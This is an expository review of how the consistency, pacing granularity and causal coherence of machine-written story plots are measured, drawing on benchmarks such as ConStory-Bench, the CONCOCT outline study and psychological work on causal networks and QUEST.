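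The paper gives two different results for its two expert writers. The text gives 171 of the 1,000 planted errors found and an F1 of 0.281, while the table gives an average of 138.5 found and an F1 of 0.229. (F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is low if either is low.) The 171 may be the better writer's score, in which case the other writer found 106. On either figure, the writers found about one error in six or seven.

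The checker, o4-mini with separate instructions for each category, made 622 reports of inconsistencies, of which 550 were correct. Its precision was 0.88 and its F1 was 0.678.

| Category (200 planted errors each) | Found by the writers, on average | Found by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 48.5 | 121 |
| Timeline and plot logic | 40.5 | 120 |
| World-building and setting | 18 | 114 |
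| Narrative and style | 18 | 70 |
| Factual and detail consistency | 13.5 | 125 |

The writers' working conditions make it hard to accept Li and colleagues' conclusion that automatic checking is more comprehensive and reliable than human judgment. The writers earned $1 a story and finished all 200 within two days. At 100 stories a day, a writer working ten hours a day would have six minutes per story, including the time to copy out passages and write explanations. The same model's stories on the benchmark average 5,424 words. If the test stories were that long, each writer had about 1.1 million words to read, which would take about 72 hours at 250 words a minute, more than the 48 hours in two days. The English majors had more than twice as long per story, and five times the pay, for a story of 730 words.

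The writers must have been skimming, as their results in the table also suggest. They did best on characterization, where an error might be a woman failing to recognise an old friend, which a reader following the characters may well notice. They did worst on details such as names, eye colours and numbers, which are easy to miss when reading fast and were the checker's best category. The test therefore shows that the checker beats two people in a great hurry, but it is little evidence of what a careful reader would find.

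The answer key also favours the checker. A language model planted the errors to fit the five categories that the checker's instructions describe in detail. The key counts all 1,000 as real errors, but human raters in the FlawedFictions study rejected about 30% of that study's planted contradictions, even after a model had screened them. If most readers would not see a similar share of the 1,000 as errors, the writers lost marks for not flagging some harmless sentences.

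### Errors nobody planted

An answer key that lists only planted errors also has the opposite fault of counting correct reports of other errors as false alarms. When human annotators for Sclar and colleagues reviewed the models' "false" alarms on the original stories, they upheld 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from o3-mini, more than a fifth in each case, but only 2 of 54 from GPT-4o-mini. The test had counted these published stories as sound, and the errors had gone unreported because nobody had looked for them.

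The team removed the stories with upheld errors, but this corrects the answer key only for errors that at least one model noticed. A student who found a real error that every model had missed would still lose a mark.

The problem is probably larger in the ConStory-Bench test, because a language model wrote those stories and language models make their own mistakes. On the benchmark, the checker reports an average of 0.27 errors per story by the same model, with none planted. At that rate, 200 stories would contain about 54 unplanted errors that the checker can detect. In the test, the checker made 72 reports that matched no planted error, and the writers averaged 71.5 each. Many of these reports could be correct. The writers' timeline reports appear least accurate, since only 40.5 of 84 matched the key, but a story with one planted timeline error can easily have another that the model added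 by accident. A review like Ahuja and colleagues' would show how many of the unmatched reports were correct.

### Errors per 10,000 words

A longer story has more room for mistakes, so a raw count of errors penalises models that write at length. Li and colleagues use the *consistency error density* instead. If a story has *e* errors and *w* words, its density is

*e* / (*w* / 10,000)

and a model's score is the average over its stories. GPT-5 and GPT-4o show why the adjustment matters. Both averaged 0.09 errors a story on the benchmark, but GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and GPT-4o's only 1,241. Their densities were 0.113 and 0.711.

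Averaging the error densities of individual stories makes scores unstable for models that write shorter stories. A single error gives a density of 8.3 errors per 10,000 words in a 1,200-word story, but only 1.1 in a 9,000-word story.

Li and colleagues also rank models on each prompt by *w*/(1 + *e*), where *w* is the number of words and *e* the number of errors, because some prompts are harder than others. This measure rewards length heavily. A story of 10,000 words with one error scores 5,000 and ranks above a flawless story of 4,000 words. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write very long texts, outranks Gemini 2.5 Pro by this measure, although its error density is more than twice as high.

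Dividing by length is fair only if the number of reported errors grows in proportion to it. Li and colleagues found that it roughly did in stories up to the benchmark's target of 8,000 to 10,000 words, but Wan and Chen found that it did not in much longer ones. They had a model judge whole stories written by an early version of their own system, and it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. Length grew fivefold while reports grew only two and a half times, so the density fell from 1.78 to 0.91 per 10,000 words. This happened because the judge stopped listing everything it could have found, much as a tired human reader would, and not because the writing became more consistent.

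### Measuring consistency in a novel

Wan and Chen check about the same amount of text for contradictions, whatever the length of the story. They insert a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words, which is the last four chapters of a 100,000-word story. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. To calculate density, Wan and Chen divide the number of reported contradictions by the number of words after the marker.

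This requires the judge to recall facts from up to 90,000 words earlier, so they tested whether it could. They planted 120 pairs of openly contradictory statements in finished stories, some close together and others as much as 101,000 words apart. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found all 120 and categorized 119 correctly. A weaker judge had found 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. A stable error density in long stories can therefore be trusted only if the judge has passed a test like this one.

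As Wan and Chen acknowledge, the planted statements were conspicuous, and natural errors are subtler. Wan and Chen also planted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other. The judge reported 25% of these pairs as the kind of contradiction being tested and 79% as an error of some kind, usually because the inserted text did not match the style around it.

The total also depends on how the reports are counted. The code that Li and colleagues released counts the *subtypes* of error present in a story, so five different contradictions about dates add only one to the total, and no story can score more than 19. Counting every report instead inflates the total, because the judge filed each planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average. Wan and Chen publish both figures.

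Small changes to the instructions also have large effects. The team ran the new instructions on 20 stories of 10,000 words, once with no chapters marked and once with every chapter marked for checking. Marking the chapters nearly tripled the number of reports. When the team checked the reports by hand, the share that were correct had barely changed, while the share of known errors the judge caught had risen from about 38% to about 91%.

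### What recent models score

In the original results from Li and colleagues, GPT-5's 0.113 was the lowest density, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.305 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.520. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, tested newer models with the same judge, o4-mini, and required stories of at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words. These are the densities when each model wrote the story directly, without a planning system around it:

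| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The densities do not rise steadily with length, and small differences between them mean little because each figure comes from only 20 stories. At a little over 3,000 words per story, a single reported error adds about 0.15 to the average. GPT-5 scored 0.31 at that length, which amounts to two errors, while GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model, scored zero. That difference is too small to show that GPT-5.4-nano writes more consistent stories.

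Wan and Chen also had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories directly, with a target of 10,000 words. Their judge's reports came to 6.2 subtypes, or 9.3 contradictions, per 10,000 words, compared with 5.4 and 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek-V4-Flash therefore has a density of either 0.66 or 6.2 on stories of similar length, depending on who measured it. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since Wan and Chen used only prompts that ask for a new story from a brief idea, which tend to produce more errors. On the five 12,000-word stories of that kind in the ConWriter test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1.32, still less than a quarter of 6.2.

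Most of the difference must come from the judges and their instructions. The o4-mini checker missed 45% of the errors planted for it, which would roughly halve its figures but not divide them by five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Comparisons between systems can still be sound if the same judge scores both in the same way. At 100,000 words, for instance, the same judge measured a contradiction density of 9.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna with Wan and Chen's rolling summary and 7.2 with their structured record. Neither number is a reliable measure of how many mistakes a reader would encounter.

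*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares an automatic judge with human readers on a small set of stories with no planted errors. Three writing systems each produced 12 stories from ConStory-Bench prompts. Human readers confirmed five error subtypes in the 36 stories, which gave the three systems error densities of 0.095, 0.096 and 0.289. The automatic judge gave the same systems densities of 0.185, 0.200 and 0.385. It found four of the five subtypes that the readers confirmed and reported four others that they did not accept.

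Here the model reported more errors than the people, whereas in the FlawedFictions study the best model and the students were equally accurate. There were so few errors that changing one verdict would shift any of these densities considerably. The human figures are also best read as minimums. Judging by the densities, the stories with confirmed errors were nearly 9,000 words long, and careful readers of stories a twelfth that length missed more than a third of the flawed ones. Some of the four rejected reports may be errors that the readers would have accepted on a second look, and both they and the judge may have missed others.

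## Granularity: steps that are too vague or too detailed

An outline with no contradictions can still tell its story badly if its steps are too vague or too detailed. Step 3 of the lighthouse outline covers everything Mara suffers in five words, "She struggles through many hardships," while step 4 uses fifteen words to describe pouring half a cup of tea.

Pacing is how granularity, or level of detail, varies from step to step. The French critic Gérard Genette studied pacing as *duration*, the relation between how long events last and how much text they take up. *NarraBench* (2025), a framework for testing language models on narrative, adopts the idea because narrators describe some events in more detail than others.

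### Detail compared with what

How detailed a step should be depends on the outline. "Mara rows out to the ship" suits a seven-step outline of the whole story. The same sentence would be too vague in a seventy-step outline where the surrounding steps have her untie the boat and fit the oars.

Ratings also depend on which steps the rater compares. Suppose an outline starts with Mara's childhood at a decade per step and gradually slows until the last steps cover a minute each. No step differs much from the ones next to it, but the first and last are far from the average. A rater who compares neighbouring steps will mark nothing, while one who compares each step with the whole outline may mark both ends.

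Word count is a poor guide to granularity. "A storm nears" has three words and is clear enough, while "Over the days that follow she faces a great many difficulties, each harder than the last" has sixteen and names no event. A step can be vague because it covers a lot of time or because it doesn't specify what happens. "Thirty years pass" covers a lot of time but is clear about what happens, whereas "Something happens to her" may cover only a second but doesn't identify the event. Step 3 is vague in both senses.

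Granularity is also different from importance. The tea is too detailed mainly because nothing depends on it. If Mara kept a spare key in the kettle, readers would want to see her lift it, and step 4 would not be a fault, even though it would still be the most detailed step in the outline. Complaints about pacing are often about importance. Wang and colleagues cite the writer Chiara Coetzee, who produced a full-length book with GPT-4 and found some of its detailed chapters "a slog", while elsewhere the model would "breeze right over big important moments with a summary".

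Finally, an outline can leave out a necessary event. Mara unlocks the lamp room in step 5 and the ship is safe in step 7, but no step has her light the lamp. A rater who can only mark existing steps can't record this omission, which has to be fixed by adding a step rather than making one more specific. Vague steps can also make it unclear whether an event is missing. The hardships in step 3 might include diving for the key, which would explain step 5, but a rater can't tell.

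### The CONCOCT rating task

Wang and colleagues had raters assess granularity. Their system, CONCOCT (Concrete Outline Control), writes tree-shaped outlines with ChatGPT and always expands the vaguest step next. They compared it with a baseline that used the same prompts but expanded every branch to the same depth. Both systems wrote outlines for 100 premises at each of two lengths, about 27 and 71 steps.

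The team hired raters through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and aimed to pay them about $20 an hour. Raters compared the two outlines for each premise, seeing only 20 steps of the long ones. They marked steps that were too vague or too detailed "compared to the rest of the outline", as well as steps with other errors, such as repetition or garbled text. The question about overall pacing defined "consistent" as consistent in level of detail. The form offered only "Outline A" and "Outline B", so a rater who saw no difference still had to pick one.

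The instructions included short examples. In one vague outline, a detective "solves the case after some happenings". In an overly detailed one, a petition reaches 50%, then 75%, then 100% of its goal. Wang and colleagues expected raters to spend about three minutes on each outline, which is less than seven seconds per step for a short outline.

| | Short: baseline | Short: CONCOCT | Long: baseline | Long: CONCOCT |
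|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred for pacing | 38.5% | 61.5% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Steps marked too vague | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| Steps marked too detailed | 3.0% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| Steps with another error | 4.0% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 6.0% |

For the short outlines, raters preferred CONCOCT's pacing by a clear margin but marked almost as many granularity faults in its outlines as in the baseline's, about 2.1 per outline against 2.3. The forced choice may explain this, since raters who find two outlines nearly equal will choose on a small difference, and the percentage of preferences records how often they favoured a system, not by how much. Raters may also have noticed an overall unevenness that they couldn't attribute to any one step. In the long outlines, the fault counts agree better with the preference, at about 1.3 faults in 20 steps for CONCOCT and 2.2 for the baseline.

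Wang and colleagues report that both preferences are statistically significant, but not how many raters judged each outline or how much the raters agreed. Those details matter a good deal when marks are this rare. If each percentage is based on about 100 independent judgments, its margin of error is nearly ten points. The study therefore gives decent evidence that raters found CONCOCT's outlines more even, but not that the advantage grows with length.

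The team also tested whether even pacing had made the long outlines worse in other ways. Raters found CONCOCT's plots more coherent in 54% of comparisons and closer to the premise in 53%, but more interesting in only 46%. None of these differences is significant. The exact percentages are consistent with a sample of only 59 comparisons, which could easily miss a real difference of ten points, so the result doesn't rule out that more evenly paced outlines are slightly less interesting.

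### How CONCOCT ranks steps

To find the vaguest step, CONCOCT uses a model that compares how concrete two texts are. Wang and colleagues trained it on pairs because they judged it too hard to score a single text. Given texts *t*₀ and *t*₁, the model outputs *M*(*t*₀, *t*₁), the probability that *t*₁ is more concrete.

The training data came from books on Project Gutenberg. ChatGPT summarised whole chapters and single paragraphs, and the team labelled chapter summaries as vaguer than paragraph summaries because they have to leave out far more. On average, ChatGPT reduced a chapter from about 5,450 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to 134, or roughly 41 to 1, and a paragraph from 72 tokens to 59. The team labelled pairs of the same kind 0.5, for a tie.

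A model trained on such pairs could rely on chapter summaries being longer or covering different subjects, rather than on their level of detail. To prevent this, the team paired summaries on similar topics and cut them to similar lengths. They also had ChatGPT write all the summaries, because existing human-written ones differed in style, and many of the chapter summaries were in bullet points.

In an outline, the program compares each leaf *n* with every other leaf *l* and takes the average:

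*M*avg(*n*) = (1 / (|*L*| − 1)) × Σ *M*(*l*, *n*)

Here |*L*| is the number of leaves, and the sum runs over all of them except *n*. The program expands the leaf with the lowest average, which is the vaguest.

Take steps 3, 4 and 5 of the lighthouse outline on their own, and suppose the model gives these probabilities that the step in each row is more concrete than the step in each column:

| | Hardships | Tea | Key | Average |
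|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 (hardships) | – | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Step 4 (tea) | 0.95 | – | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| Step 5 (key) | 0.90 | 0.30 | – | 0.600 |

Step 3 has the lowest average, so the program prompts ChatGPT to split it into smaller events. ChatGPT might generate two events, in which Mara wades across a flooded causeway and a falling slate cuts her hand. These events replace step 3 as leaves, and the program recalculates the averages before choosing the next step to expand.

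The program also checks that each new event is more concrete than its parent and doesn't merely repeat it. If an event fails, ChatGPT rewrites it. The average only has to rise slightly, by at most 0.001 for each expansion still to come. With twelve expansions left, a new event would need to exceed step 3's 0.075 by at most 0.012. "She meets with further trouble" would pass with an average of 0.09, although it is hardly clearer than the step it replaces. Wang and colleagues kept the threshold low because ChatGPT sometimes failed to produce an acceptable event with a higher one. They suspect that weak filtering caused an uneven passage in one of their outlines.

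This procedure can't shorten steps. The half cup of tea stays in the outline, and the program can only add detail to the other steps until the tea stands out less. In a short outline, it may run out of expansions before that happens, which may be why the share of over-detailed steps barely fell there.

### Why the model and the raters disagree

The model was 90% accurate on pairs from its own test set. Wang and colleagues then tested it on steps that raters had marked in the short outlines, comparing each marked step with others from the same outline. It was 54.9% accurate on steps marked too vague and 54.1% accurate on those marked too detailed, where chance accuracy is about 50%.

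GPT-4's accuracy was only 0.415 on the model's own test, but it nearly matched the model on the steps that raters marked too vague, with 0.544. The model's large lead on summaries therefore almost disappeared when the task was to predict what raters would object to.

One reason is that the model learned to recognise a type of summary rather than vagueness. Wang and colleagues define concreteness as the degree to which language refers to things that people can perceive. Among the "relatively easier" pairs that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got wrong, they list one in which a boy called Colin sees a robin taking food to its mate and asks for tea. In the other text, a man credits his musical gift to his closeness to nature and sometimes feels like one of the animals. The text about the man is labelled as more concrete, but the GPT models chose the one about Colin, which surely is more concrete by the paper's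 own definition.

These labels can be wrong because a chapter summary can contain a vivid sentence, which is still labeled vague if the program keeps it when cutting the summary short. Some of GPT-4's errors on the test may therefore have been good judgments, and an accuracy of 0.900 partly measures how well the model reproduces a flawed label.

The model's training texts also differ in length from outline steps. When the program cut both texts in a pair to the same length, that length was between 25 and 180 tokens, while a step such as "John struggles to find his toothbrush" has fewer than ten.

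That step comes from a CONCOCT outline about a man who can restart either his day or his entire life. When John restarts his life, the outline covers it in a single step, in which he makes different choices but some events happen the same way. It then divides his new appreciation of small things into so many sub-events that he admires a beautiful sunset twice and savours a good cup of coffee. "The small things in life" is abstract, so the model probably rated that branch as vague and the program kept expanding it. A reader would more likely want to know what John did with his second life.

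Readers can also find a step vague when most of its wording is concrete. In the baseline's outline for the same premise, John has lunch with Sarah and, because he knows what is coming, manages to "say the right things". Wang and colleagues object that the outline never explains what those things are. The step names two people and a lunch but omits the detail the reconciliation depends on. A model that compares wording has no basis for weighting that detail more heavily than a minor one.

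The choice of test steps also puts the model at a disadvantage. CONCOCT produced half the short outlines, and it had already expanded the steps in them that the model rated vaguest. The vague steps left for raters to find would tend to be ones the model had missed.

The marks may also be unreliable. The raters worked quickly, and one might have marked a step that another would have accepted. If raters often disagree, even a perfect model of vagueness would score well below 1. To test this, a second group of people could do the model's task, choosing the vaguer of a marked and an unmarked step from the same outline. Picking the marked step nine times in ten would suggest that the problem is the model, while a rate of only six in ten would suggest that much of it is the marks.

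### When uneven pacing is better

CONCOCT aims for uniform pacing, which Wang and colleagues concede is only one possible goal. Human authors often describe major events at length and skip over minor ones. A lighthouse outline that covers the autumn in one step and the night of the storm in six is probably better for being uneven, but a rater asked to choose the more *consistent* outline should still mark it down.

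Tastes in pacing also change. Critics have come to find brief moments more literary than months or years, and Underwood (2018), in *Why Literary Time Is Measured in Minutes*, traces this preference to a long, gradual change in the pacing of English-language fiction. An outline that a modern rater finds too hasty might have seemed normal to an earlier reader.

An outline can also be evenly detailed and still pace its plot badly. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares Wikipedia synopses of films with synopses that GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, genres and opening situations. People with a background in English or story analysis located five turning points in each of 440 texts, which averaged 38 sentences. The team divided each turning point's sentence number by the number of sentences in the text, so 0.5 means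 the middle.

The first three turning points, up to the moment when the hero can no longer go back, came at similar positions in both groups. GPT-4 reached the major setback and the climax earlier, and spent less of the text on them. Making every sentence equally detailed would not necessarily fix this. The positions are judgments, though, and in a related test people identified the setback correctly only 45% of the time and the climax 50%.

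*Echoes in AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a study with expert writers. Human authors usually prepared a twist carefully and developed it to keep up the tension, while machine-written stories often sped up as they went on and left the plot partly unresolved. Both findings concern models that have since been replaced. But they describe a failure to slow down at the right moment, which raters looking for consistency might not penalise.

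There is still a case for outlines with equally detailed steps. They would be a neutral starting point, since the drafting program can vary the pace by writing three pages for one step and a paragraph for the next. Yang and colleagues' DOC varied the length of its passages, but Wang and colleagues switched this off so that the stories would keep the pacing of the outlines.

Their test of finished stories also supports evenness, because it asked a different question. Raters chose the excerpt with the more *natural* pacing, meaning a level of detail that felt natural and comfortable, so they were free to reward variation. They still favoured stories from CONCOCT's evener outlines in 57.2% of comparisons. With ChatGPT as the writer, most of the unevenness was probably accidental, so removing it did more good than harm. That may not be true of a system that varies its pace deliberately.

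### Asking whether the pace suits the story

Some questions let raters accept variation in pace when it serves a purpose. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) worked with professional writers and teachers to develop fourteen yes-or-no tests of creative writing. One asks whether the compression or stretching of time feels "appropriate and balanced". Another asks whether the story shows insight into the balance between summary and scene, which plays out events as they happen. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 short stories and explained each answer. They praised varied rhythm but failed stories whose pace was too slow or too fast "without purpose".

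Stories from *The New Yorker* passed the pacing test 94% of the time, compared with 61% for Claude 1.3, 53% for GPT-4 and 8% for GPT-3.5. The scores of these 2023 models are out of date, but the human result is still useful because published fiction varies its pace a great deal, and experts who judged whether the variation worked accepted nearly all of it. Judging pace this way does reduce agreement somewhat. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.39 for pacing and 0.27 for scene and summary.

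A single yes or no also doesn't show an author where to revise. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), which uses the same tests to have language models review stories, splits the pacing question into two steps. Its prompt requires the model to list every scene that compresses or stretches time, then argue whether the technique succeeds in each. Raters in the CONCOCT study had to combine both steps in one mark.

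Other recent questions are broader and harder to interpret. *HoWToBench* (2026) has a model rate fiction from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including "Pacing and Rhythm", which covers whether the story progresses in a balanced way and whether the events have tension and momentum. A low score could mean that the author rushed the climax or that the climax was dull regardless of its pace.

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) treats too little detail and too much as separate faults. To help train a small model to write stories, it uses a model judge with a list of faults, each with its own penalty. Over-summary means reporting important events from a distance instead of playing them out. Over-explanation includes spelling out what a scene has already shown and repeating descriptions. Each carries a penalty of up to 15 points. The judge must treat choices that appear purposeful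 and effective as craft, and must not penalise summaries of unimportant events that only connect others.

| Writer | Over-summary | Over-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| POLARIS-9B, the trained small model | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the same model before training | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 6.6 | 12.9 |

Every model lost more points for saying too much than for saying too little, whereas Wang and colleagues' raters marked more outline steps as too vague than as too detailed. This may be partly because an outline is already a summary, while prose gives a model room to repeat itself. But over-explanation isn't quite the same as excessive detail. The half cup of tea doesn't explain or repeat anything, so it might escape both penalties. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so its own low penalties call for some caution.

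Raters could instead say what they would change. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 trained writers edited 1,057 short passages by language models and gave a reason for each of their 8,035 edits. Unnecessary or redundant exposition accounted for 18% of the edits, and a lack of specific detail was a separate category. Both problems were about as common in passages the writers rated highly as in poor ones, while clichés and awkward phrases were rarer in better passages. Overall quality scores would therefore be a poor way to detect writing that is too vague or too detailed.

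A better task for outlines might combine these ideas. Raters would read the premise and the complete outline, then pick out the few events the plot depends on. They would then mark each place where the outline speeds up or slows down sharply and choose whether to expand the step, shorten it or leave it alone. In the lighthouse outline, most would presumably expand the hardships and shorten the part about tea. Raters could mark a slowdown for the storm and still leave it alone, so the author would not be penalized for it.

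This would take more than three minutes per outline, and raters might disagree about which events matter. It would also rule out cutting a 71-step outline to 20 steps, because a rater can't tell whether a kettle needs to be described in detail without seeing what happens to it later.

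## Causal coherence: consequences without causes

In a hypothetical plot, Mara winds the clock, a storm nears, her cousin arrives from the city, the harbour master paints his boat, Mara posts a letter and a ship reaches port. The events are consistent and have about the same level of detail, but none causes another, so they are more like a list than a plot.

Causal coherence is the degree to which earlier events enable, cause or motivate later ones. A story can lack it even if it contains no contradictions.

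### Causes, conditions and motives

A physical cause brings about its effect, as when a wave capsizes a boat. An enabling condition only makes the effect possible. Having the key lets Mara open the lamp room but doesn't make her open it. A motive is a goal or feeling that gives a character a reason to act, such as Mara's wish to save the ship.

These distinctions separate steps 5 and 6 of the lighthouse outline. In step 5, Mara has a motive for unlocking the lamp room but lacks an enabling condition, which the outline rules out because the key is in the sea. In step 6, the harbour master has a boat to give her, but the outline omits any motive for giving it.

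Older story generators often produced plots with the second fault, because many of them used planners. A planner is a program given a starting situation, a required ending and a list of actions, each with its requirements and effects. It searches for a sequence in which every action is possible when it happens. Riedl and Young (2010), in *Narrative Planning*, give the example of a castle with a king, a knight and a princess, where the king must end up dead and the princess locked in the tower. A planner can solve this in two actions by having the princess kill the king and then lock herself in the tower.

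Both actions are possible, but readers will wonder why the princess does either. In a longer plot with the same ending, she loves the knight and refuses the king's proposal, so the king locks her up and the knight kills him. Riedl and Young point out that banning princesses from killing kings would be a poor remedy, since a princess might have good reason to kill a king who was attacking her.

### The counterfactual test

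In *Causal Thinking and the Representation of Narrative Events* (1985), the psychologists Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek treated a story as a network of events. Two events are linked if, in the circumstances of the story, the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. Physical causes, enabling conditions and motives all pass this test.

Fletcher and Bloom (1988), in *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, apply it to a story about a farmer who wants his dog to bark and frighten a stubborn donkey into the barn. The dog refuses, so the farmer asks the cat to scratch the dog, but the cat refuses too. The farmer then drops a stone on the cat's tail, the angry cat scratches the dog, the dog barks and the donkey jumps into the barn. The barking and the jump are linked because the donkey would have stayed outside if the dog had not barked. The farmer's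 request and the cat's refusal are also linked, because the cat could not have refused without being asked, so the network includes failed attempts as well.

In the lighthouse outline, most of the links start from the storm in step 2. The storm leads to the unlocking in step 5, because Mara, having thrown the key away, would presumably have left the lamp room shut otherwise. It also leads to the rescue in step 7, because the ship would have been safe in calm weather. The unlocking also leads to the rescue if the reader assumes that Mara then lights the lamp. The main chain therefore runs from the storm to the unlocking to the rescue.

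The other steps are harder to connect. The tea in step 4 has no links in either direction. The hardships in step 3 can't be tested, because the step names no event. Throwing away the key in step 1 is a dead end, since Mara would have opened the lamp room more easily if she had kept it. The storm probably links to the gift of the boat, since the harbour master would be unlikely to hand over his boat on a calm evening. But the gift may be a dead end too, because no step shows Mara using the boat.

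Adding the fisherman who finds the key in his net would connect step 1 to the rescue through a chain of causes. He could not have found the key if Mara had not thrown it away, and she could not have unlocked the door if he had not returned it. The unlocking still wouldn't depend directly on step 1.

The test fails when an event has a backup cause. Suppose the lamp alone would have saved the ship, and so would a warning that Mara carried out by boat. The ship would still have been saved without either one of them, so neither counts as a cause of the rescue under the test. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, consider such cases enough to refute the simple counterfactual account of causation. This is only a limited problem for rating plots, because a rater who finds two sufficient causes can record both, and the rescue is still explained.

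### What readers remember

Trabasso and van den Broek found that readers remember an event better the more causal links it has to the rest of the story. Readers also better remember events on a chain that connects the opening to the outcome. Trabasso and his colleagues found that readers also judge well-connected events to be more important.

Fletcher and Bloom replicated the memory results with 48 psychology students. Each student read eight stories of ten sentences, then wrote down all they could remember of four of them. Whether a statement belonged to the main causal chain accounted for 24% of the variation in how often students recalled it, and the number of causal links accounted for 22%. A third measure, the number of other statements about the same people, objects or events, accounted for just 2% on its own. The first two measures overlap, so all three together accounted for only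 27%. Connecting a plot's events causally therefore does much more to make them memorable than repeating the same names throughout.

This is good evidence that readers keep track of causes. It is weaker evidence that densely connected plots are better, since the students recalled the stories but didn't rate them. Other factors also accounted for nearly three quarters of the variation in recall.

The results may also help explain why readers miss contradictions. In Fletcher and Bloom's most successful model, readers keep the latest event on the causal chain in mind as they begin the next sentence. A detail that causes nothing, such as the colour of a character's eyes, would soon drop out of mind. The two novelists in the ConStory-Bench test did worst on such details, though their haste may also explain this.

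### Necessary causes and sufficient ones

The counterfactual test shows only whether an earlier event was *necessary* for a later one. By this test, the storm counts as a cause of the harbour master's gift, but it doesn't explain why he would help a woman he hates. A cause is *sufficient* if the later event is likely to follow from it in the circumstances. An unexplained consequence is an outcome with no sufficient cause or motive, so it can have links in the network and still need explaining.

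Human writers don't give every event a sufficient cause, though, so it would be a mistake to demand one. In *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing*, Van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues (2000) had 30 students read a 37-sentence story, stopping at 16 points to write a sentence about what happened next. Two judges then decided how each new sentence related to the one before it.

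In one example, a man called Jimmy opens a door and walks through the doorway. If the next sentence is "Jimmy slammed the door behind himself," walking through was necessary but not sufficient, since he could have done many other things. If the story continues with him outside the room, walking through was sufficient, but the new sentence adds almost nothing. If he adjusts his collar, there is no causal link.

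Of the 480 sentences that the students wrote, 414 had a causal link to the sentence before, and in 409 of these the new event was the consequence. The earlier event was necessary but not sufficient for 221 of the 409 consequences, both necessary and sufficient for 181, and sufficient but not necessary for 7. So in more than half of the consequences, the earlier event made the new one possible without making it likely. The other 14% of the sentences had no causal link to the one before, so some causally unconnected events are normal in human writing. However, the judges compared each sentence only with the one before, so a few of these may have had causes further back.

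How much explanation an event needs depends on how unlikely it is, given what the story has already established. Readers don't need to know why Jimmy slammed the door, because people often slam doors, but they would want a reason if he had set fire to it. If the words "who hates her" were missing from step 6, the harbour master's gift would be an ordinary kindness in a storm, and few raters would object to it. Because he hates her, the gift needs a motive, and the outline doesn't provide one.

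### Scoring answers to "why" questions

If a plot lacks motives, readers should have trouble answering questions about why its characters act as they do. The psychologist Arthur Graesser and his colleagues developed QUEST, a model of how people answer such questions. As Cardona-Rivera, Price and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Question Answering in the Context of Stories Generated by Computers*, QUEST represents a story as a graph of events, states and goals. Arrows connect an event to the goal it triggers, a goal to the larger goal it serves, and a goal to the action that results.

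To find good answers to a "why" question, the procedure starts from the action and the goal behind it. It follows the arrows to larger goals and traces back to the events that triggered any of these goals. In one computer-generated heist story, Ethan picks a guard's pocket to get the prison key. The good answers are that he wants to open the jail, to go into it, and to free his friend Frank. The procedure classes anything it can't reach as a bad answer. When Graesser's team asked people to rate answers, the ratings generally matched these predictions.

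The graph for the harbour master's gift would contain only his goal of giving Mara the boat, with no larger goal and no event that triggered it. The only answer to "Why did he give her the boat?" would be that he wanted her to have it, which explains nothing. If Mara had earlier pulled his son from the water, the rescue would trigger the goal and be a good answer.

Riedl and Young used QUEST to compare a conventional planner with their own, IPOCL, which requires every deliberate action to serve a goal that some event has given the character. Both planners received the same characters, loosely based on *Aladdin*, and the same ending, in which King Jafar marries Jasmine and the genie is dead. In the conventional planner's story, the knight Aladdin kills a dragon, brings the king a magic lamp and later kills the genie, all for no stated reason. In IPOCL's story, the king orders Aladdin to fetch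 the lamp, and Aladdin kills the genie because it looks threatening.

Thirty-two computer science students rated possible answers to "why" questions from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). One group rated 52 question-and-answer pairs about the conventional story, and the other rated 82 about IPOCL's longer one. A programmed version of QUEST had already classed each answer as good or poor. Riedl and Young expected IPOCL's readers to rate the good answers higher and the poor ones lower than the other group did.

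| Average rating | Conventional planner | IPOCL |
|---|---|---|
| Answers predicted to be good | 2.99 | 3.20 |
| Answers predicted to be poor | 1.30 | 1.19 |

Both differences are small but in the expected direction. Only the difference for poor answers was statistically significant, though the one for good answers narrowly missed the usual threshold. Each planner contributed only one story, so the test can't separate the effect of the method from that of the particular plot. IPOCL's text also stated some motives outright, with sentences such as "Aladdin wants the genie to die." Riedl and Young acknowledge this but believe that readers would have inferred the motives anyway.

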